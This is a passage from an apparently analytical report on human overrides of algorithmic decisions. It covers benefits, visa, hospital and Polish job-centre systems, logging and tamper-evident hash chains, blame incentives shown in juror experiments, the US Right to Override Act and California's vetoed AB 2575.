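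The questionnaire gives even less detail about visas. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* describes a system that automatically approves the eligibility of routine visitor visa applications from overseas. An officer then assesses admissibility and makes the final decision. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analysed the assessment of this system and found that it reports audit trails, change logs, access controls and override logging, but repeatedly notes that many of the underlying materials are not public. Outsiders can learn that the department logs overrides, but not necessarily what an entry contains or how often officers override the system.

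Under that assessment, officers do not learn the triage rules or receive the system's analysis. This should make them less likely to defer to the machine, but it also makes disagreements harder to record. If the system approves an applicant's eligibility and an officer then finds the applicant ineligible, the officer can explain what she saw in the file, but not why she disagreed with an analysis she never received. The department would have to match the system's output with her decision afterwards to show that the two differed.

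Applicants get even less information. Das and colleagues quote a Reddit post about a traveller to Japan whom Canada refused a transit visa because of insufficient funds. He had reported C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours, and the poster asked whether this was not enough. The system does not refuse anyone, so an officer would have made that decision. A specific reason for the refusal would have helped the traveller, but an override log might not have.

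Access to records may matter a great deal when a dispute reaches a court or regulator. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, people challenging a decision succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had some evidence of how the system behaved, and in one of 11 when they had none.

That gap almost certainly exaggerates the effect of access, as Stewart acknowledges, because the cases differ in other ways. People with strong claims and good lawyers are probably more likely to obtain evidence. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so access almost inevitably overlaps to some extent with having a good case. One researcher did all the coding, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still unresolved.

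Stewart's proposed remedy, which is more persuasive than the percentages, would let people test a decision by changing the inputs and seeing whether the result changes. The cleaner could ask the office to run her claim again with 13 March as the date her job ended. If the software then approved the claim, she would have good evidence that the old wage had caused the refusal. The office could run that test only if it had kept the inputs and could still run the version of the software that produced the refusal.

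### Reason codes and free text

An overseer can record the reason for an override by picking a reason code from a list or by typing free text. If there are 300 overrides a month and each typed note takes two minutes, the notes take ten hours. Picking a code might take five seconds, or 25 minutes for all 300.

Codes are much easier to count than free text. If 200 overrides carry the label "outdated payroll data", the analyst can quickly find the faulty feed. In free text, the same fault might appear as "old wage", "hotel slow to report" or "left in March", and a search for "payroll" would miss all three. But the code is of little use to someone investigating a single claim, because it does not show whether the caseworker phoned the hotel or simply believed the claimant.

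The wording of the codes matters too. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software warns that two drugs interact, and a doctor must choose a reason to override the warning. "Benefit outweighs risk" fits almost any prescription, so a hurried doctor can pick it without thinking, and a pharmacist learns nothing from it. "Patient has taken both drugs for a year" is better because the pharmacist can check it against the patient's history. However, a list of such specific codes becomes long, and a doctor may just choose the first one.

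Free text is most useful for recording reasons that the designers did not foresee. Spanish police officers may raise a woman's VioGén risk level because of signs that the form does not reflect, and the designers cannot list codes for all such signs in advance. If officers keep describing the same sign in their notes, the ministry can consider adding a question about it to the form.

The benefits office could ask for one code and one sentence about the evidence. Each month the analyst could read 20 of the sentences, check that each matches its code, and add a new code if the same explanation keeps appearing under "other". The office should also tell caseworkers to leave out personal details that are irrelevant to the override, which may include a claimant's illness or violent partner, because everyone with access to the log could read them.

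### When exceptions become routine

Good notes are of little use if there are too many to read. Hospitals can have this problem with emergency access to patient records, often called "breaking the glass". A clinician who normally has no permission to see a record enters a reason and gets access at once, and someone reviews the entry afterwards.

Suppose 1,000 employees each declare an emergency twice a month to open a patient's record, mostly because their ordinary permissions are not updated when patients move between wards. At five minutes an entry, checking all 2,000 would take a reviewer about 167 hours a month, which is roughly a full-time job. If she checks a random 100 instead, and two of the 2,000 entries come from a nurse looking up her neighbour, she has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. Even then, the nurse's entry would not stand out, because almost everyone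 else has also declared a false emergency.

A stricter reason form would only slow down honest staff. The hospital would do better to fix the permissions. If that left 100 real emergencies a month, the reviewer could read every entry in a little over eight hours.

The benefits office has the same problem on a smaller scale. If 200 of its 300 monthly overrides correct the payroll fault, those corrections make the other 100 harder to notice, and these may include a favour to a friend or a fault that nobody has identified yet. Once the office repairs the feed, the team leader has only 100 entries a month to read.

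### Making later edits visible

The team leader also needs to know that nobody has altered an entry since the caseworker made it. Restricting who can edit the log helps, but its administrator can still change entries and may have something to hide. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable, although it does not prevent them.

It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

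*hash of entry n = H(text of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)*

H is the hash function, and the plus sign means the software joins the two pieces before hashing them. Part of the cleaner's log might look like this, with invented four-character hashes instead of the 64-character ones a common function produces.

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software refuses the claim | 0000 | 7c1e |
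| 2 | Caseworker 07 grants €900 a month | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Office sends the letter | a94b | 03fd |

Suppose an administrator later changes €900 to €1,190. When an auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2, she gets 5e20, but entry 3 still contains a94b. The administrator could change that value too, but this would alter the hash of entry 3, so he would have to replace the hash stored in every later entry.

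A computer can rebuild the chain in seconds, so a chain that stays entirely in the administrator's hands offers little protection. The office therefore needs to give the latest hash to someone outside his control, for example by emailing it to an external auditor every evening. If the administrator then rebuilt the chain, its hash for that evening would no longer match the auditor's copy.

The chain cannot show whether an entry was true when it was made. If the caseworker wrote that she phoned the hotel but never did, the log will preserve her false note. The chain also cannot reveal an override that the software never logged, or show whether Caseworker 07 made an entry herself or a colleague used her password. The administrator can remove or rewrite entries made since the last evening's email without being detected, because nobody outside has a hash that covers them. When a mismatch appears,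 the auditor knows that something has changed but needs a backup to find out what the entry used to say.

To correct an honest mistake, such as typing 13 March instead of 12 March, the caseworker should add a new entry that refers to the old one, just as the office adds the outcome in May. Deletion is harder because the office may have a legal duty to erase a claimant's details while keeping the rest of the log. It can store the details separately with a random value and put only a hash of the two in the chain. The random value stops people from guessing the details from the hash. The office can later delete both the details and the random value without breaking the chain.

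### How records change the work

Staff may work differently if they know their employer is recording them. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues use the title phrase to describe how an organisation reshapes its work so that it can keep records for accountability. They adapt the idea from a 1993 article by Philip Agre about computers that track human activity. In this process, someone breaks a job into units that a computer can record, sets rules for how they fit together, gets staff to work that way, installs the means of recording and analyses the results.

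The benefits office might define a review as opening a file, choosing a result and picking a code. The log would then leave out a phone call to a hotel, and a caseworker who spent half an hour on the phone would just look slow. She could respond by making fewer calls, which would make the log tidier but the decisions worse.

Staff can also satisfy the measure without doing the work. Chappidi and colleagues cite "coffee badging", in which employees who must come to the office swipe their cards and leave soon afterwards. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours. If the benefits office judged reviews by how long a file stayed open, caseworkers could open a file and leave it unread.

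To see how often such effects occur, the researchers surveyed 100 people who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful and thorough. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and 47 said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

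The survey shows that both kinds of effect occur, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. Its respondents were people with software experience recruited through an online platform, and most had no more than five years in their roles. The results rely on what they said about their own workplaces. The questions also covered records of algorithmic systems in general, so the percentages may not hold for caseworkers who override benefit decisions.

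One respondent had seen people change large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and change it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log that covered this information would have exposed both changes, but it would not expose a caseworker who chose a convenient code from the start. To find her, the office would have to check some of its records against outside sources, for instance by ringing the hotel again.

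## What happens to the person who overrides

A mistaken override has the caseworker's name on it, while a wrong refusal that she lets stand looks like any other machine decision. She may therefore have a personal reason to let the software refuse a claim she thinks is valid.

### How sure an overseer must be

Suppose a mistaken override costs the caseworker *b*, and following the machine when it is wrong costs her *c*. These costs might be a reprimand, a lost bonus or a lawsuit, measured in the same units. Let *p* be the probability, in her judgement, that the machine is wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*b*, and following the machine has an expected cost of *pc*. She does better by overriding when

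*pc > (1 − p)b*, or equivalently *p > b/(b + c)*

If *b* and *c* are equal, she should override whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If *b* is nine times *c*, she must be more than 90 per cent sure that the machine is wrong. If she then sees 100 refusals and correctly judges each one 80 per cent likely to be wrong, she protects herself by accepting them all. That leaves about 80 errors, compared with about 20 if she had overridden them all.

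The office may want her to override on much weaker evidence. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful grant, the same formula gives a threshold of 20 per cent. Between 20 and 90 per cent, the office would want her to override, but doing so would be against her own interests.

Even without a harsh manager, the expected penalty for a mistaken override can be nine times that for a wrongly accepted refusal. This happens if the office gives the same reprimand for both mistakes but discovers 45 per cent of mistaken overrides and only 5 per cent of wrongly accepted refusals.

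Effort raises the threshold further. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the case herself. She gains γ for a correct decision and loses β for an incorrect one, and solving the case costs her λ in effort. She accepts the AI's answer whenever

*P(AI is right) ≥ P(she is right) − λ/(γ + β)*

If γ and β are both 1 and the cost of effort is 0.2, a caseworker accepts the AI's answer unless she is more than ten percentage points more accurate. For example, she would follow an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time even if she would be right 88 per cent of the time herself. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. In this model, a bonus equal to the cost of effort would remove the ten-point gap, but a larger one would pay her to decide cases herself even when the AI is more accurate.

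Effort and blame together can remove the incentive to override. If *b* is 9, *c* is 1 and an override takes effort worth 1, the caseworker gains nothing by overriding even when she is certain the machine is wrong. Many caseworkers would still override, because they care about the claimant or take pride in their work. The formula describes the pressure on them and does not predict how often they give in.

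### The moral crumple zone

Overseers who follow the machine also risk being blamed. After a serious accident, people look for someone to hold responsible, and the overseer is often the nearest person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called such an overseer a "moral crumple zone", because the overseer absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

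The operator in the Tempe crash only partly fits this description, because both her inattention and Uber's failings contributed to the crash. An inquiry that looked only at her would have missed the faults that Uber later corrected.

Restricting what an overseer can do may worsen her position even when it makes the system safer. *Don't blame me* (2026) discusses a person who oversees a drone and can no longer select its most dangerous manoeuvres. The restriction may prevent crashes, but it also weakens the connection between her choices and the outcome, and in the extreme case she becomes a scapegoat. In the paper's experiment, some participants could choose among six actions. Others could choose among only four or two or, at the extreme, had just one, with the rest greyed out because a simulated AI had classed them as unsafe.

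A benefits office could create the same problem with a screen that offers only "confirm". The caseworker's name would appear on every refusal, although she had no other option. The record should instead name whoever removed the other options.

### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Medical malpractice experiments can measure part of the difference between *b* and *c*, because researchers can keep the injury the same and change only the doctor's decision. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge an invented case of ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

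Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The mean ratings below are rearranged by the dose the doctor actually gave.

| Dose given | Had the AI recommended it? | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
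| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, Americans rated the same dose 1.22 points less reasonable when the doctor had given it against the AI's advice. This was true of both doses, including the ordinary treatment. In 2023 the difference was 0.42 points. Attitudes may have changed, but the drop could also come from who remained in each sample, since both studies excluded many people who failed attention or comprehension checks.

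Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the public, but they too rated rejecting standard advice lower than accepting it (5.31 against 6.03). They came from four academic hospitals and may judge differently from experienced court experts.

The penalty may be larger when a machine finds something that a doctor misses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a 2025 study, led by Grayson Baird and Michael Bernstein, that gave more than 1,300 people one of two invented lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or cancer. In the radiology trade press, AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the percentages who sided with the patient.

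| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI also missed the abnormality, its agreement did not significantly help or harm the radiologist. When the radiologist contradicted a correct AI, the share who sided with the patient was 17 percentage points higher in the brain-bleed case and 13 points higher in the cancer case.

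A radiologist reviewing a flagged scan is probably under more pressure than these numbers indicate. If she wrongly dismisses the flag, the patient may die and the family may sue, whereas wrongly following it leads to an unnecessary test, which is much less likely to end in court. Her *c* is therefore close to zero, and she needs to be almost certain before she overrides.

Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." This pressure to agree with the AI leads to more tests, more worry and higher bills for patients. Because of the legal implications, people who read brain scans in the study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also found it difficult not to follow up a positive AI result. They noted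 that a false alarm could lead to an invasive procedure with possible complications.

A hospital's records can add to this fear. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images themselves. A family's lawyer could then show the jury the spot that the machine marked and the radiologist dismissed.

Disclosing a system's error rates gives an overseer some protection. Once participants knew that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73 to 49 per cent. The effect was smaller for cancer, so a lawyer could not count on it. A benefits office could measure how often each type of refusal is wrong and record that rate with the override, so that a caseworker could later show her doubts were reasonable.

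Overseers also seem to be blamed less when there is evidence that they formed their own view first. In a 2026 experiment by Bernstein and others, which Penn State describes, 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found that she had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53 per cent if she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The second reading takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

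These experiments test reactions to a page of text, whereas a real jury would hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them. The experiments begin with an injured patient, so they cannot show how often a doctor who overrides an AI causes harm.

### Pressure through targets

A manager can discourage overrides without mentioning them, by raising the number of claims a caseworker must handle. Suppose a caseworker has seven hours a day to deal with claims that the software has marked as doubtful. Accepting the software's answer takes five minutes, and phoning an employer to check it takes another 30. She has time for seven phone calls if her target is 40 claims a day, four if it is 60, and none if it is 80.

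*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore lists as a principle of human oversight that overriding should not harm a person's career under a "throughput metric", a measure of how many cases someone completes. The office could follow this principle by counting a claim that needs a phone call as seven ordinary ones, because it takes seven times as long. Staff could then mark easy claims as difficult, so someone would have to check a few of the claims marked difficult.

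Targets for agreement with the machine do more direct damage. A health insurer's software might predict that each of 100 patients will need 20 days in a nursing home, and a manager might tell the reviewer to keep the average stay within 2 per cent of that prediction. This allows her 40 extra days in total. If three patients develop infections and each needs another 15 days, she can fully extend only two of the stays unless she sends somebody else home early. The third patient's treatment then depends on how many others fell ill, even though the target looks moderate because it applies to an average.

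If the same limit applied to each patient separately, it would allow less than ten extra hours. The reviewer would still have formal authority to override, but she could not grant one extra day without missing her target.

At a U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Edward Markey spoke of nurses who cannot override clinical software without permission, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In his office's press release *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), he added that staff can face sanctions for overriding. The release gives no figures to show how common such sanctions are.

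### The Right to Override Act

In response, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. As of 30 August 2026, LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in the Senate's health committee, with no action since its introduction.

The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the output of a clinical decision support system. If software warns of sepsis and a nurse decides that the patient needs no tests, she has overridden it, even if she never presses a button or replaces the result. The bill covers systems that follow clinical guidelines as well as those that learn from data, and it protects health insurers' staff who decide what a plan will pay for. The nursing-home reviewer in the example could qualify if she is a licensed health professional or makes coverage decisions for the plan.

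#### Rights and the joint committee

The bill would require an employer that uses such a system to let health professionals override it in a timely manner when they judge it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. It sets no specific deadline. Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override, and accept feedback about outputs that are often wrong.

Each employer would need a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, and a seat for the union if staff have one. The committee would meet at least every three months to review the policy and suggest improvements. The employer would have to review the suggestions but could reject them all. Nurses who kept overriding the same false alarm could still raise it at these meetings.

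#### Override data

"Override data" covers any data about following or departing from the system's outputs, including metadata and audit data. A list of the nurses who accepted every warning would count, as would a list of those who dismissed them. The employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing such data about a specific professional, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify.

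The bill prohibits sharing the data but does not stop a hospital from collecting it. The bill also does not define "sharing". If the IT department sent a nurse's override rate to her manager, she could argue that this was sharing, and the hospital could reply that the data never left the building.

There are two exceptions. The employer may share the data when it informs a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision in the patient's care. It may also share the data in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings that involve malpractice, negligence or a breach of any law. The bill has no exception for an internal inquiry after an injury, so a hospital that wanted to learn from a mistake before anyone sued might have to do so without naming the clinician, though it could still review how the AI performed.

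#### Retaliation and penalties

Employers could not dismiss, demote or discipline someone for overriding a system in line with the bill's rules. The ban would also cover penalties such as a worse schedule, a poor evaluation, a denied promotion or the loss of admitting privileges. Separate provisions would protect people who complain, give evidence or discuss a possible violation with a colleague.

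The hard cases would involve careless overrides. Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis warning without looking at the patient, and the hospital fires her. The hospital would say it fired her for failing to examine the patient, while she would say it was for overriding the software. A court would have to decide whether she had exercised professional judgement at all.

For retaliation, the Department of Labor could impose civil penalties of up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. The worker could also sue, and the court could award:

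- actual damages, including back pay, or up to three times as much;
- $5,000 to $20,000 for each adverse employment action;
- $10,000 to $100,000 for each violation of the whistleblower provisions;
- lawyers' fees, and temporary reinstatement while the case continues.

An arbitration agreement signed before the dispute could not prevent her from going to court. The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the rules on policies, training and override data, with its own civil penalties.

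Under section 303, the bill gives clinicians no protection against malpractice or negligence claims over care provided through an override. In the blame model, suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 9, with 5 coming from the employer's reaction and 4 from the risk of a lawsuit. Even if the bill removed the employer's part completely, the clinician would still need to be 80 per cent sure before she overrode the machine.

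### California's veto

California came closer to passing such a law when AB 2575 reached the governor in September 2026. The bill's sponsors were a nurses' union and a federation of labour unions, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). It would have banned retaliation against workers for relying on a clinical system, or declining to, when they exercised professional judgement, according to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The Right to Override Act expressly protects only workers who decline to rely on a system.

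The hospitals mainly objected that the bill went too far. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that the association read the bill as shielding clinicians from remedial action when their overrides harmed patients. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

The blame model gives a reason to take the hospitals' worry seriously. If clinicians faced no personal consequences for overriding, *b* would be zero, and a clinician who feared being blamed for following the machine would do best to override it at the slightest doubt. A rule that protects reasonable overrides but lets an employer act on careless ones avoids this problem, though someone has to judge which overrides are reasonable.

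Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026 partly for that reason. Holland & Knight reports that he doubted whether the state's labour commissioner had the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. He also thought it impractical to test whether an employer had acted "solely based on" the worker's decision, as the bill required. The EU's platform directive protects overseers from dismissal for doing their work. Courts applying it face a similar problem of proof but no medical question.

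AB 2575 also addressed the risk of being blamed for not overriding. A company that sells a faulty diagnostic tool can argue that the doctor should have noticed the error and overridden it. If a court accepts the doctor's failure as a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the fault and the harm, the company may escape liability. The bill would have barred developers and hospitals from using this defence. Ortega called health workers' position a "double bind", because they can be blamed for overriding the tool and for not overriding it.

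Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, points out that the veto message for AB 2575 does not discuss the bill's protections for clinicians who disagree with a machine. On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which from 1 January 2027 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians exercise independent judgement. Clinicians will therefore be expected to exercise that judgement without the protections in AB 2575.

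In Europe, too, much depends on who can pass the blame to whom. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* recounts that the European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, helps injured people with disclosure duties and presumptions that a product was defective. The paper argues that until late 2027, the contract between the companies involved will settle whether an overseer can really step in, if anything does. A benefits office that signs its supplier's standard terms should check whether those terms make caseworkers responsible for every error they fail to catch.

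### Who may see the override data

An auditor needs to trace each override to a person so that she can find a caseworker who grants claims to friends. But the survey by Chappidi and colleagues suggests that caseworkers have reason to fear that managers will use the same data to count how often each of them disagrees with the machine.

One compromise is to give managers only totals. If the ten caseworkers make 300 overrides a month and 200 of them correct the same payroll fault, the total is enough to show that the feed needs repair. Totals are much less useful for finding out who makes mistakes. If the other 100 overrides are mistakes, the total is the same whether each caseworker made ten or one made 55 and the other nine made five each. The office should improve its guidance in the first case and talk to the one caseworker in the second.

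Totals can also identify people by subtraction. If the office publishes override totals for all staff and for all staff except trainees, and it has only one trainee, anyone can work out how many decisions she overrode. A rule that every published group must contain at least five people would not prevent this, because both groups are large enough. The office also has to check the differences between its reports.

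A second approach replaces each name with a code, or pseudonym. The analyst can then see that one code accounts for 55 of the mistaken overrides without knowing whose it is. But if she also sees that this person made a change at 7:10 on a Saturday morning, when only one caseworker was on duty, she can find the name on the staff rota. The office could show her the week instead of the exact time, and give the list matching names to codes to someone outside the caseworkers' line of management.

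Changing the codes every three months would prevent the office from building long profiles of its staff. It would also hide a caseworker who makes one suspicious grant each quarter. The office has to decide whether it is more worried about surveillance or about slow, careful fraud.

The third compromise keeps names sealed until something goes wrong, such as a complaint, an injury or a lawsuit. The Right to Override Act comes close to this for data that leave the employer. Sealing names would spare most staff any scrutiny, but if a caseworker uses an override to give a friend money he should not receive, the friend will not complain. If she makes six such grants and a reviewer checks a random tenth of all overrides, the reviewer has about a 47 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A reviewer who gets access only after an incident may never see any.

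Revealing names only for overrides that ended badly would also worsen the imbalance between *b* and *c*. A caseworker who wrongly changed a result would face an inquiry, but one who wrongly accepted a result would not. An office that allows access after an incident should therefore open the record of whoever last dealt with the claim, whether or not that person changed the result.

A workable arrangement for the benefits office would combine the three. Managers would see team totals, the analyst would see codes, and a reviewer outside the line of management could obtain names after an incident or for a small random sample. The reviewer should not be able to pass a caseworker's override rate to the person who sets that caseworker's bonus.

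The sample should include outputs that caseworkers opened and accepted. If they accept 1,000 a month, rechecking a tenth of them at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours a month. Under the earlier assumptions, this would raise the chance of discovering a wrongly accepted refusal from 5 to about 15 per cent, provided the recheck found every error in the sample. If the office still discovered 45 per cent of mistaken overrides, a caseworker would need to be about 75 per cent sure the software was wrong before overriding it, instead of 90 per cent.

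## Why overrides are rare and what a low rate shows

A caseworker may leave a machine's decision alone because she fears blame for changing it, or because she lacks the time to question it or the information to see what is wrong with it. The decision may also be right. A 1 per cent override rate could therefore mean that the software is excellent or that staff rarely check its output.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

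Counsellors in Polish job centres could overrule the software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a ministry figure that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the early rate at just under one in 100. About a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile, which shut them out of the regular programmes. Unemployed people had no procedure for appealing against a profile, so they depended heavily on the counsellor's decision.

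The option to change a profile was well known, since 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once, but they rarely used it. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor had profiled 234 people once, a change rate of 0.58 per cent would mean 1.4 changes per counsellor, or just under three for each counsellor who had ever made one.

#### Too little time

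The profile depended on 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records, and the counsellor answered the other sixteen by interviewing the person and choosing from fixed options. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less.

Staff also had to justify each override in writing. If the justification took three minutes to type, changing one profile used up more than half the time of another interview. AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason staff accepted the computer's result.

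#### Too little information

According to the EDPS, the software presented its results in a way that made it hard for counsellors to judge whether the results were accurate or suited the person. The interviews made this worse, because the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer options from the unemployed. It feared that people would give false answers to get more help.

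The counsellor asked what the person was ready to do to improve her chances of work. The options included moving house, working shifts and commuting for more than an hour and a half each way. Someone who would gladly work shifts but didn't think to mention it could appear less willing than she was. She couldn't correct the answer because she never saw what the counsellor had ticked.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed one unemployed person who did not know which profile the counsellor had assigned them or what the profiles meant. People who don't know this cannot point out a mistake, and a counsellor with five minutes per person is unlikely to find it without their help.

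#### Pressure from above

The EDPS reports bans by local managers, but the AlgorithmWatch article it cites mentions only that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, so there is better evidence for this fear than for the bans.

Counsellors had reason to be nervous about overrides, because the ministry could see every change in the computer system and the software displayed a warning that it recorded them all. The training materials gave one ground for an override, a mismatch between a person's attitude and his answers. Counsellors were therefore told to act on suspicion, but had much less guidance on how to treat an honest person whose circumstances did not fit the form.

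*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that earlier research on oversight had focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines. It adds four external influences on caseworkers: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish case supports this wider view, because training on automation bias would not have made the interviews longer.

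#### Changes that the log missed

Counsellors could also influence a profile before the software calculated it. One question asked why a person had difficulty taking up work, but homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the main problem was the lack of an address, or the option about job-search skills and self-presentation if she thought it was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

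A counsellor who chooses different answers to get the profile she wants has in effect overridden the software, but the log records that she accepted its result. The 0.58 per cent figure therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the profiles. It also averages over offices that used the profiles very differently. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer in effect decided, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment.

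The low override rate of 0.58 per cent did not mean that staff were satisfied with the software or confident in it, either. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

### Good software, automation bias and rare errors

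A low override rate can mean that the system is rarely wrong. If benefits software gets one claim in 1,000 wrong, perfect overseers would change 0.1 per cent of its results. Neither the Polish rate nor VioGén's rate of about 5 per cent shows how many results needed changing.

Automation bias can keep the override rate low even when overseers have the information and authority they need. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. They were free to disagree with the AI, but their accuracy fell significantly when its suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. Because the experiment had so few readers and images, it is better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is in a busy clinic.

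Showing reasons on the screen does not necessarily help. In another experiment the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easy-to-understand explanation. In the cleaner's case, "income of €1,450 exceeds the limit" is clearer than "refused: income", but it could make the same mistake more convincing. The date of the payroll entry would be more useful, because it gives the caseworker a reason to doubt the figure.

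People also stop looking for errors that they hardly ever find. Suppose a caseworker reviews 40 claims a day. If 2 per cent of the results are wrong, she comes across an error on most days. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, she comes across one every 25 working days, or once in about 83 hours of reading at five minutes a claim. After a month of correct results, she will find it hard to expect a mistake in the next file.

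Better software can make the staff who check it less alert. Suppose an update reduces the errors in 10,000 claims from 200 to 50, but the share that staff catch drops from 60 to 20 per cent. They then miss 40 errors instead of 80. The update is still worth having, but they would have missed only 20 if they had stayed as alert as before.

#### Bainbridge's impossible task

Lisanne Bainbridge described a more basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes at length. An organisation installs a computer because it does a job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

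An overseer who can only judge whether a result seems acceptable will catch absurd errors but miss plausible ones. Any caseworker would notice if the software awarded someone €90,000 a month. But the decision to refuse the cleaner looks ordinary, because the file shows a wage above the limit and the software applied the rule correctly to that wage.

Bainbridge's argument is strongest when the computer and the operator work from the same data. A caseworker who phones the hotel learns something that wasn't in the software's data, so she can correct its decision without being better at applying the rules. But she still needs some sign of which claims to check by phone, because the office receives about 460 a day, too many to call every employer.

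### The same rate from careful and careless staff

Three quantities determine the override rate. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong outputs that overseers catch and correct, and *f* the share of right outputs that they mistakenly change. Then

*override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f*

The first term counts correct overrides and the second counts mistaken ones. Two invented offices, each with 10,000 cases and software that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, show how little we can learn from the total.

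| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | 60% | 10% |
| Correct overrides | 120 | 20 |
| Share of right outputs changed | 5% | About 6% |
| Mistaken overrides | 490 | 590 |
| All overrides | 610 | 610 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 80 | 180 |

Both offices report an override rate of 6.1 per cent, although staff in Office A catch six times as many errors as staff in the other office. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so changing even a small share of the right ones produces far more overrides than correcting most of the wrong ones. Most overrides in both offices are therefore mistaken, and staff add more errors than they remove.

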